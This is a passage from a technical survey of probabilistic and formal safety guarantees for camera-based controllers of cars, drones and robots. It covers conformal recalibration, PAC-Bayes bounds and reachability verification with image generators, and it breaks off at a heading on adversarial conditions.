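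In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give a short example in which this circularity makes a safe system unsafe. The error in their example is in the model of the plant's motion, not in perception, but the mechanism is the same. In the controller's model, the state x changes at the rate u. The true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so a positive input lowers x instead of raising it. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1.

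The calibration runs use the constant input u = −0.3, which makes x grow, so every run is safe. Over two units of time, the largest model error in a run is below 1.34 with probability 90 percent. A safety filter then uses this bound to guard against model error, and chooses an input of at least 0.84 wherever x is between 0 and 1. According to the model, this input pushes x away from the boundary, but it actually pushes x towards it. With the filter, every run leaves the safe set within about 0.63 units of time, and the model error exceeds the calibrated bound each time.

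Geng and colleagues avoid the problem because they use the error bounds only to analyse a fixed controller, so the calibration runs and later runs come from the same closed loop. Yang and colleagues' grid also helps, because its bound applies at every state in the workspace, wherever the controller steers the car. The bound still requires the sensor noise at each state to stay the same, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

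The circularity also makes calibrating on whole journeys less useful in practice. An engineer with 13,809 recorded drives of one car could apply the zero-failure test to the closed loop directly. An error bound would be more useful if it still held for a new controller, but changing the controller changes the distribution on which the bound depends.

### Recalibrating after limited changes

One remedy is to change the controller in small steps, recalibrate after each one and allow for the shift that the next step can cause. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, developed this approach for a car among pedestrians and a drone among other drones, who may react to the vehicle's movements. The planner keeps a safety distance r from each predicted path. It starts with a distance so large that it is known to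 be safe, runs the plan many times and computes the conformal bound q from the prediction errors. The next distance must satisfy

r_next ≥ q + κ·|r_next − r|

The constant κ limits how much the errors can grow for each metre by which the safety distance changes. It combines the sensitivity of the plan to the distance with the sensitivity of the others' movements to the plan. When q is smaller than r and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

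r_next = (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ)

In the drone simulation, the initial distance was 8 metres, the first conformal bound was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next distance was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the distance was 1.02 metres.

Each new plan has a PAC guarantee before its first run. In the pedestrian simulation, with 1,000 runs per update, the method kept coverage at the 90 percent target while the safety distance shrank to about 0.78. When the planner recalibrated without the κ term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the distance had settled. Calibrating only once also gave coverage near zero. The drone simulation was a less demanding test, because all the methods avoided every collision. The other drones had been trained to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to changes in the plan.

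The guarantee depends on a valid κ, an initial plan that is already safe and the ability to repeat the same situation many times. The proof that the distance converges also assumes that κ is below one third, although in the drone simulation the distance settled near 1 metre with κ = 0.6. Each update adds its δ to the bound on the chance of at least one false certificate. With δ = 0.05, that bound reaches 100 percent after 20 updates, so a long sequence needs a much smaller δ at each step. Both papers by this group correct for δ with a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. At ε = δ = 0.01, this formula needs 23,026 runs to give any bound, while the binomial rule needs 459.

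In the 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extend the method to safety filters and note that their limit on the sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest estimating it from data instead, although this lowers the confidence in the guarantee somewhat. For a camera, the allowance would also require a limit on how quickly the perception error changes as the car's path changes. This is the slope bound of Dean and colleagues, which samples alone cannot establish.

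Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration without adding an allowance for the next change. They run the controller, recalibrate, move the bound part of the way to the new value, and repeat until the bound stops changing. If a change in the bound always leads to a smaller change in the next one, the process converges to a bound that matches the behaviour it causes. The guarantee applies only once the bound has converged.

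In simulations of three vehicles avoiding each other, with a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, a single calibration on 1,000 runs led to a miss rate of 40.4 percent. Calibrating in four rounds of 250 runs reduced it to 11.0 percent, or 7.1 percent when the predictor was also retrained in each round. With two vehicles, the single calibration was too cautious. Its miss rate was 0.3 percent against a permitted 15 percent, and the vehicle kept so far from the other one that it sometimes got stuck. The bounds did not always converge reliably. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, they began to change again after more rounds.

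### Adjusting the bound during use

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the distribution changes. It adjusts the bound after every frame, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, do for a predictive controller. At frame k, the method computes the conformal bound for a working failure probability ε_k and then updates it:

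ε_{k+1} = ε_k + η·(ε − miss_k)

miss_k is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers ε_k, which widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. With ε = 0.01, 99 hits cancel one miss. If ε_k falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite, so a miss is impossible.

This feedback limits the total number of misses, but not when they occur. With η = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.01, adding up the updates shows that 36,000 frames can contain at most 361 misses, however the conditions change. Suppose the car drives for 100 seconds on an easy road without a miss, so that ε_k rises from 0.01 to 0.11 and the interval narrows. It then enters a tunnel where every error is larger than any in a fixed calibration set. Twelve misses in a row can occur before the interval becomes infinite. If each frame is one control step, that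 is long enough for a constant error of 0.4 metres to push the lane car out of its safe set, which takes seven steps.

Zhou and colleagues also give the interval different upper and lower limits, which they learn from data. This suits machines like the lane car, which tolerates much larger overestimates than underestimates at the edge of its lane. Their controller can use a tighter limit on the side where errors matter more. The adaptive rule itself guarantees coverage only in the long run, so it does not bound the probability of a miss on a particular journey.

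The update also needs the true value after each step to determine whether a miss occurred. A controller that predicts the car's next position can get the true value by measuring the position one step later. A perception map's output can be checked this way only if another sensor measures the same quantity more accurately, and most cars have a camera because they lack such a sensor.

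## Bounding the whole path from sensor to action

Even without a second sensor to measure the perception error, an engineer can usually tell whether the car left its lane, and that is enough for a guarantee. The engineer treats everything between the camera and the steering as a single function, runs it in many randomly chosen situations and bounds how often it fails. Robotics papers call a function from sensor readings to actions a policy.

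### One environment, one sample

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) calls each situation an environment. An environment includes everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as obstacle positions, gusts of wind or the shape of an object a robot arm has to grasp. For the lane car, one environment could be a whole drive, with its road, weather and traffic. The policy runs once in each environment and receives a cost between 0 and 1. The simplest cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for any other run.

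As with conformal scores for whole journeys, each run counts as one sample, and the environments must be independent draws from one distribution. The engineer doesn't have to describe that distribution, but must be able to run any candidate policy in the sampled environments, usually in a simulator.

The zero-failure test would require environments that played no part in training. Like scenario and VC bounds, PAC-Bayes theory, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, lets the engineer train and certify a policy on the same environments, but its formula does not include the number of network weights.

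### The PAC-Bayes bound

The theory works with probability distributions over policies. Before seeing the sampled environments, the engineer chooses a prior P₀, for example a normal distribution over the weights of a network. After seeing them, the engineer chooses a posterior P. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior does not have to follow from Bayes' rule. In each new environment, the robot draws one policy at random from P and uses it for the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled environments,

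C ≤ C_S + √R, where R = (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)

C is the expected cost in a new environment and C_S is the average cost in the N sampled environments, both averaged over policies drawn from P. The confidence parameter is δ. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior, and it grows as the posterior concentrates on policies that were unlikely under the prior. If the prior gives 50 policies equal probability and the engineer settles on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9.

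The proof starts with a single policy that has true cost c and average cost ĉ in the N environments. The expected value of exp(2N·(c − ĉ)²) is at most 2√N. The expected value of its average over the prior P₀ is also at most 2√N, because the prior does not depend on the sampled environments. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ. To get from the prior to a posterior P, the proof uses the fact that, for any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P₀. Setting f = 2N·(c − ĉ)² gives (C − C_S)² ≤ R. This holds for every posterior at once, so the engineer can search for the posterior with the lowest bound.

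The bound exceeds the observed cost even if training leaves the posterior equal to the prior (KL = 0). With N = 4,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is then 9.45 and R is 0.00118, which gives a gap of 3.4 percentage points. Halving this gap takes slightly more than four times as many environments.

A second version of the bound is tighter whenever its value is below 25 percent:

C ≤ (√(C_S + R) + √R)²

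For a policy that never fails in the sampled environments, this reduces to 4R, which is 0.47 percent in the example.

### Why a poor prior makes the bound vacuous

A cost between 0 and 1 is never above 100 percent, so a bound of 100 percent or more contains no information. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Neural networks easily produce one, because the divergence adds up over all the weights. If the prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and their means are μ₀ and μ, then

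KL(P‖P₀) = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

If training a network with 13,943 weights shifts each mean by one standard deviation, the divergence is about 6,970, and with 4,000 environments √R alone is 93 percentage points. If each mean shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is about 70 and √R is 10 points. A larger σ reduces the divergence for a given shift, but the posterior then has to perform well across a wider range of random weights. A posterior that shrinks to one exact set of weights has an infinite divergence from a normal prior.

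A good prior therefore has to be close to good policies, but it must be chosen without using the data that the bound is computed on. The usual way to find one is to split the data, train the prior on one part and compute the bound on the other. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, trace this idea to a 2006 paper. They also credit PAC-Bayes with the first meaningful bounds for deep neural networks, which Dziugaite and Roy published in 2017.

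### A drone in an obstacle course

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) applied the theory to a simulated drone with a depth camera. They believed this was the first guarantee of its kind for vision-based planning with neural networks. The drone flew through a tunnel with randomly placed cylinders. A network with 13,943 weights received a 50-by-50-pixel depth image, chose one of 25 short manoeuvres, and repeated this with the next image. The penalty was the share of the 12-second run that remained when the drone hit an obstacle, or zero if it hit none.

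They trained the prior in 480 separate environments, which took about 22 hours. The training method, evolutionary strategies, perturbs the weights at random, runs the perturbed policies and shifts the distribution towards those with lower costs. They then drew 50 policies from the trained prior, gave them equal probability, and used convex optimisation to find the posterior over these 50 policies that gave the lowest bound. A second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot on uneven slopes. The cost was the share of a six-metre course that the robot failed to cover. Both experiments used δ = 0.01.

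| Environments | Drone: certified cost | Drone: measured cost | Legged robot: certified cost | Legged robot: measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| 2,000 | 23.0% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 17.8% |

The drone's measured costs, which come from 5,000 new environments, hardly changed between 1,000 and 4,000 training environments, so the additional training environments improved the certificate but barely improved the flying. With KL = 0 and an observed cost of 18.4 percent, the second version of the bound gives 23.0 percent for 2,000 environments and 21.6 percent for 4,000, the same as the certified values. This suggests that the posterior stayed close to the prior and that almost all the learning took place in the 480 environments used for the prior.

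The 4,000 environments thus served mainly as a test set, and a simpler method would have given a slightly tighter bound. If the engineer had frozen one policy and tested it in 4,000 fresh environments, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the bound 2.4 points above the observed cost. The certified cost in the table is 3.1 points above the measured one. PAC-Bayes has a clearer advantage when there are too few environments to reserve thousands for testing.

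A cost of 18.4 percent is also not a crash rate. If every crash happened halfway through the run, that cost would mean crashes in 37 percent of the courses. Majumdar and colleagues did guarantee a collision-free rate for a simulated ground robot trained in 1,000 environments, which was 87.9 percent averaged over new environments. For a simulated arm trained on 2,000 objects, they guaranteed a grasp success rate of 70.6 percent.

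### What the engineer gains and gives up

The bound requires no state estimate and no limit on how abruptly the perception error can change. It also doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, although a sharper camera may need a larger network, with more weights that can move away from the prior. The policy can even misjudge its position in every frame as long as the run ends well. Methods that bound the perception error have to allow for such errors even when they are harmless, which is why Yang and colleagues could guarantee so much less for their racing car than it achieved in tests.

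In exchange, the engineer learns little about where the policy fails, because the guarantee is an average over environments. It is also an average over the posterior, so a policy with a weight of two percent could crash in every environment and add only two points to the bound. If a manufacturer draws one policy and installs it in a whole fleet, the bound does not cover that particular policy. With a finite list of policies, the manufacturer can instead put all the weight on one. For 50 policies and 4,000 environments, this widens the gap from 3.4 to at most 4.1 points.

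The certificate covers only runs of the length used in training, 12 seconds for the drone, and only environments from the same distribution. Veer and Majumdar note that it does not cover, for example, gusts of wind that never occurred in training. Certified costs of around 20 percent are far too high for a road vehicle. More environments alone would not help, because the bound can never fall below the policy's true cost, which was about 18 percent. Even a policy that never failed would need about 20,500 environments to bring the second version of the bound down to 0.1 percent per run at δ = 0.01.

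### Newer bounds

Research from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the data the bounds need and extended them to new cost functions. Tasdighi and colleagues work with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They froze policies for five simulated walking and running robots, ran each policy for 100 episodes and trained a second network to predict the total reward. Their certificate bounds the squared error of this prediction.

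Splitting the data into six parts and training a predictor on each in turn tightened the bound. At each stage, the method bounds only how far the new predictor's error exceeds a fixed fraction of the previous predictor's error. This difference varies less than the error itself, so it takes less data to estimate. For the simulated humanoid, the method's bound was about as tight as the older bounds were with twice as much data.

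*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total reward directly. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. In earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, the number of samples needed grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million for γ = 0.99, which made the bounds vacuous in practice. In the new bound, it grows as 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100. On four simulated robots, the new bound gave informative lower limits on the reward, which rose during training. However, the formula contains the mixing time, the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the system, which Zitouni and colleagues estimate from data. If the estimate is too low, the bound overstates the guaranteed reward.

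Costs without an upper limit require a different proof. Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, give one for costs based on squared deviations and control effort. For a simulated wheeled robot, they chose among 100 controllers using ten runs of each, and the chosen controller's cost was less than two percent above that of the best possible controller. They describe the bound for this robot as conservative, because it allows for the fastest growth an unstable system could show. The bound was less conservative for a stable example with one state variable. But even with 10,000 runs per controller, their formula adds about 0.39 to an observed cost that includes 1 from the starting state alone.

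Other work links the theory more closely to classical control. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses network architectures that keep the closed loop stable by construction, so stability does not depend on the samples. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) defines the probability distributions over the closed loop's responses to disturbances.

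These results bound rewards, prediction errors or control costs, mostly in simulations where the controller receives the state directly. None of them lowers the certified failure rate of a robot that steers by camera or depth sensor, so the collision rate of about 12 percent that Majumdar and colleagues certified in 2020 remains a useful reference point.

Some researchers use PAC-Bayes theory only to improve training. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a PAC-Bayes term to the training objective for robot-arm policies that imitate human demonstrations. They multiply the divergence between the posterior and the prior by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, because larger factors kept the two too close together. With this scaling, the quantity they minimise is no longer a valid bound, and they report no certificate.

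The term helped most on the hardest task, hanging up a tool, where the best setting raised the success rate in simulation from 64 to 86 percent. The bound behind the method applies to the error in predicting noise added to the demonstrated actions, not to task success. On a task in which two arms pass an object, that error fell by about two thirds in one comparison, but the success rate also fell, from 76 to 70 percent.

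### Tests on hardware

Majumdar and colleagues also flew a real drone, a Parrot Swing, through obstacles in a netted area. Training in 1,000 simulated environments had given a guaranteed collision-free rate of 88.6 percent, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Its depth readings came from a simulated sensor, so the trials did not test a real camera. The results are consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to confirm it, because two failures are also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure probability of up to 28 percent.

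*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later method that did use camera images on a real four-legged robot. The method's developers trained the robot's policy in simulation, used a second set of environments to refine it and compute a PAC-Bayes certificate, and then tested it in real indoor spaces.

A certificate from simulation carries over to the real machine only if the simulator reproduces the distribution of real outcomes. Testing the real machine avoids that assumption but requires many trials. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that, with 95 percent confidence, the failure probability is at most 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and at most 5.8 percent after 50.

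Repeating the same trial gives a weaker guarantee than running the same number of independent trials. Yeganegi and colleagues report 200 successes in 200 runs on a real robot arm. If the runs were independent, they would bound the failure probability at 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the runs were 20 planned movements, each executed ten times without feedback. Counted as 20 samples, they support a bound of only 13.9 percent.

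Simulation can also supplement real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs the same policy in a small number of matched real and simulated environments, uses the differences to correct the simulator's bias, and then adds many more simulated runs. In its experiments, this method needed 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials to reach a similarly tight bound on average performance.

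In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) sample only the starting states. For each of N random starting states, they try to prove that a fixed policy stays safe under every visual condition that a learned image generator can represent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of safety is then at least the proven share of starting states minus a margin, which is 2.6 percentage points for N = 4,000 and δ = 0.01. The result no longer averages over lighting and weather, but it depends on how closely the generator's images match those of the real camera.

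## Verifying the loop with a model of the camera

Ma and colleagues used an image generator because a proof requires a stated set of inputs. When the lane controller receives the offset directly, that set is every number between −1 and 1. For camera images, the set would have to contain every image the camera could produce on the road, and nobody knows how to write that set down.

### No formula for a pedestrian

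*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem using the example of a self-driving car that must not run over pedestrians. A formal requirement would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian. But there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one that allows for weather, lighting and camera angle. Any array of pixel values is technically an image, but few arrays make sense as pictures, and no formula identifies the ones that do. A program that could find the pedestrians in any array without error would already solve the problem that the car's perception map is meant to solve.

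The difficulty does not arise when the inputs have a physical meaning. Researchers had already proved safety properties of a neural network that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They could state the requirements as inequalities because the network's inputs include the position of the other aircraft.

For cameras, Girard-Satabin and colleagues include a simulator in the requirement. The simulator g turns a configuration s, such as the positions of the pedestrians and the weather, into an image. If f is the perception program, the requirement becomes

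Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds for every configuration s

where Φ might be the condition that f reports every pedestrian listed in s. A pedestrian is now whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for one. A proof over a range of configurations covers infinitely many images, including images that nobody has ever rendered.

*Generate and Verify* (2020) applies a similar idea to a network that estimates the distance to a lane marker from a car's front camera, but it uses a learned image generator instead of the simulator. If the proof fails, the verifier generally returns a configuration that violates the requirement, and the generator can produce the image for which the network's estimate is wrong. A simulator or generator that replaces the camera is called a surrogate. Perception contracts don't need a surrogate because they limit the perception map's output instead of describing its input.

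### Propagating sets of states

To prove that a car stays in its lane, the engineer has to follow the closed loop over time. Reachability analysis does this for a set of starting states by computing, at each time step, a set that contains every state the loop could be in. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, every run from the starting set is safe for the period analysed. Suppose the lane car starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and its perception errors are at most 0.1 metres. After one step it is still within 0.9·0.5 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.5 metres of the centre, so it never leaves that region.

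With a surrogate for the camera, the method has five steps:

1. The engineer collects images with known states and trains a generator that turns a state into an image. Many generators also take a few latent variables, extra inputs that account for differences between images taken in the same state.
2. The engineer joins the generator to the controller and the equations of motion. The combined function takes a state and the latent variables and returns the next state. The image is now an internal step, so the function has only a handful of inputs.
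3. The software divides the starting states into cells.
4. For each cell, it bounds the pixels that the generator can produce, then the controller's commands and then the next state. It repeats this at every time step.
5. It marks a cell safe if the resulting sets avoid the unsafe states, and unsafe if a simulated run from the cell reaches one. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again. Cells that remain unresolved at a preset limit count as undecided.

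Cells can remain undecided because the computed sets are larger than the true ones. For example, if a lane car has a = 1.4 and an offset x between 0 and 0.5 metres, its steering correction, −0.5·x, is between −0.25 and 0 metres. If the software treats the offset and correction as independent, it combines the largest offset with no steering and gets a maximum next offset of 0.7 metres. The true maximum is 0.45 metres. For a smaller cell, from 0.4 to 0.5 metres, the same calculation gives 0.5 metres, which is much closer.

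### From a runway to an emergency stop

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple control law steers based on these estimates. The generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight simulator images, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools could not handle the generator's layers.

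The analysis divided the two-dimensional state space into 16,384 cells. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it provably stays there. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The undecided cells on the runway were those near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

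Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two reasons why the computed sets were too large. First, the analysis lost the link between state and command, as in the lane calculation. They preserved it by analysing the generator, controller and equations of motion together. Second, the software enlarged each set to whole cells before continuing. They reduced this effect by analysing two or three time steps at once. The final region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

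They also introduced a harder test, in which a car brakes for a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle, and the images are greyscale, with 32 by 32 pixels. Each of the 10,000 cells spans 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car at 0.3 metres per second moves only 1.5 centimetres per step, but if it might cross into the next cell, the software must assume it could be anywhere in that cell, up to 0.6 metres further on. These overestimates add up until the computed set of possible states reaches the obstacle. Analysing one step at a time therefore could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car far from the obstacle.

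By analyzing three steps at once, Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulation had found 3,463 unsafe cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Lowering the control rate to five times a second cut the undecided share to 3.5 percent because the analysis rounded less often, but it also made the controller slightly worse, with 4.4 percent more unsafe cells.

### Newer surrogates

If a scene consists of a few known objects, the engineer can derive the images from geometry instead of training a generator. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) split the image of a two-link robot arm into its links. Each link's rotation and shift follow from the joint angles, so a range of angles gives provable limits on every pixel. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, computing these limits took 4 seconds for a pendulum (two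 state variables), 17 for a pole balanced on a cart (four) and 26 for the arm (four). Estornell and colleagues report enclosures for several time steps rather than a share of cells verified, and the enclosures became looser over longer periods.

A street is harder to divide into objects with known motions. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) represents a three-dimensional scene with Gaussian splats, a cloud of blurred ellipsoids, and computes bounds on the images from a continuous range of camera positions.

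*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the generator's latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. Training penalises differences between the real and generated images, both in their pixels and in the controller's response to them. In the Mountain Car task, the second penalty reduced the deviation between real and surrogate runs from 3.05 to 0.07 percent of the state range. However, it also fits the surrogate to one controller.

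They also changed how the software splits undecided cells. For each state variable, it cuts the cell in half along that variable, simulates a run from the centre of each half and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs. It then splits the cell along the variable with the largest total. This helps with variables that a single image does not show, such as the speed of the cart under a balanced pole, which affects all the later images. With this action-guided rule, 8 percent of the starting set remained undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 18 percent when the software split the widest dimension. A rule that considered only the current action never split cells along the cart's speed and left 86 percent undecided.

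*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) revisits the braking test. The method first simulates to find unsafe cells, then propagates sets forwards from each remaining cell. If that fails, it also works backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it. This resolved every cell of the greyscale version. About 1,030 of the 1,043 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time were spent on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

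| Study | System | Image size | State variables | Share decided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Braking | 32 × 32 grey | 2 | 61% | 374 GPU-hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking | 32 × 32 grey | 2 | 100% | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking | 32 × 32 colour | 2 | 82% | 550 GPU-hours |
| Geng and colleagues | Mountain Car | 96 × 96 grey | 2 | 99% | 400 seconds |
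| Geng and colleagues | Pendulum | 96 × 96 grey | 2 | 96% | 400 seconds |
| Geng and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 96 × 96 grey | 4 | 92% | 800 seconds |
| Geng and colleagues | Braking | 96 × 96 grey | 4 | 44% | 800 seconds |

The computing times are not directly comparable. The analyses by Geng and colleagues cover 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the pole and two seconds for braking, and their braking test starts 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues cover 11.9 seconds, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. Almost all of their undecided colour cells are ones they had not yet analysed. They estimate that the full colour test would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

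The two groups disagree about latent variables. Geng and colleagues argue that a GAN's latent variables enlarge the set of images and have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range to allow. In their tests, the computed sets were 2 to 637 times larger with a GAN. Akinwande and colleagues object that a surrogate with one image per state leaves out the variation in lighting and weather that makes cameras hard to verify. Their colour surrogate has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof for a cell therefore covers every height in that range, even if the height changes from frame to frame. This guarantee is more useful outdoors, although the height of the sun is only one of many conditions that affect an image.

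More accurate perception can also be harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a small convolutional perception network but only 10 with a larger one that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the smaller one.

### What the proof covers

All these proofs concern the surrogate, so they do not cover images that the surrogate cannot produce. If no generated image contains fog, the proof does not apply to driving in fog.

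Katz and colleagues measured this gap by finding the generated image closest to each training image. The training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so close matches are not evidence about other runways or weather. After their first results revealed unrealistic images at the edges of the latent variables' range, they reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which excluded those images from the proof.

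The fully resolved braking test used a less faithful surrogate than the unfinished one. Its greyscale GAN scored 0.45 for similarity on held-out simulator frames, where identical images score 1, while the colour surrogate in the unfinished test scored 0.82. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

A PAC bound can statistically link the surrogate loop to the real machine. The engineer draws random starting states, runs both from each one, and records the largest distance between the two trajectories. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a limit q that the distance in a new run will probably not exceed. The engineer then enlarges every computed set by q. If the enlarged sets still avoid the unsafe states, the real machine is safe with at least the probability that the distance stays within q. Geng and colleagues described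 this step in an early version of their paper but left it to future work in the later version.

This link reintroduces the assumptions that the proof avoided. The real runs must be independent draws from the conditions of use, and the limit q may fail in a new town or after the controller changes. The proof about the surrogate holds at every state in a cell, but the combined result is only an average guarantee.

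It also takes at least as many real runs as the zero-failure test, which needs no surrogate. The advantage of the surrogate is that q does not depend on the safety requirement, so an engineer who later wants to check a narrower lane can reuse the same runs.

### A model built from samples

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially under environmental disturbances. Some researchers therefore leave out the images and model only how often the perception map gives each estimate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with a test of whether it still holds in a new environment.

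The method first divides the states and the estimates into cells. For each state cell, it collects sample estimates and counts how many fall in each estimate cell. It uses these counts to compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate cell. The controller and the equations of motion then determine which state cells can follow. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a network of states in which some transition probabilities are known only to within an interval.

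Next, a program called a probabilistic model checker searches for the probabilities within these intervals that make the system least safe. This gives a PAC guarantee on the probability that a run fails. However, the published algorithm divides δ among the possible estimates in each state cell, but not among the cells. With 576 cells and δ = 0.05, up to 29 cells on average could contain a wrong interval, so a guarantee for the whole model needs a smaller δ in each cell.

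The third step uses data from the new environment. For each state cell, Peper and colleagues start with a uniform prior over the possible error distributions and update it with the new estimates. They then compute the probability that the true distribution lies within the original intervals. If the true distribution lies within those intervals in every cell, the old safety guarantee also applies in the new environment.

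The first test simulated an agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. It used 200 estimates in each of 576 grid cells. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69 percent for the most distant start to 84 percent for the closest. In a separate comparison, halving the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guarantee from 3.6 to 99.98 percent, so a low guarantee may reflect a coarse grid more than a dangerous system.

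Peper and colleagues then shifted the estimates to create ten new environments, in which the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. The confidence that the old model still applied was 0.0000 in all ten, compared with between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment. The method therefore detected large shifts reliably. The test does not show whether it detects small ones, because they excluded shifts that they could not clearly classify.

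These confidence values are also medians over all cells, while the theorem requires the lowest value. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data produce very low values. But up to half of the cells can have lower confidence than the median, and the controller may steer the machine into those cells.

In the second test, a network estimated the car's position in Mountain Car from noisy images, with 100 images for each of 1,008 cells. Building the model took about five minutes. The car was guaranteed to reach the top with a probability of 99.91 percent from two starting states. In both, it was already moving fast and could reach the top in three or four steps, so the result covers only the easiest part of the task.

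The model also treats the perception error in each frame as a new random draw that depends only on the state. Suppose the lane car's perception map makes an error of 0.4 metres in one image out of ten, and seven such errors in a row can push the car out of its safe set. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given series of seven frames all have the error is one in ten million. If they come from a dirty lens that affects one drive in ten, the chance is one in ten. Both cases give the same counts in each cell, and therefore the same model.

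As with the surrogate, a direct test can give a stronger result from the same data. Peper and colleagues collected 1,000 complete runs in each environment of the first test. All the runs in the original environment succeeded, which is enough, without the model, to bound the failure probability at 0.46 percent with 99 percent confidence. The model is useful mainly for cases not covered by those runs, such as a different starting point for the agent.

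## Why random sampling does not cover an attacker

All the guarantees so far assume that the conditions a machine meets are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. If the lane controller has a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01, up to one percent of drives may still end in failure. An attacker who can find and recreate one of those drives can make the car fail every time. The correction for distribution shift does not help, because the attack raises the probability of failure from at most 0.01 to 1. The total variation distance ρ is therefore at least 0.99, and the corrected bound ε + ρ reaches 100 percent.

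Random tests can come close to the worst case when only one number is uncertain, as they did for the lane car's margin, but they can miss it by a factor of a thousand for an image with a million values.

### Random and chosen changes

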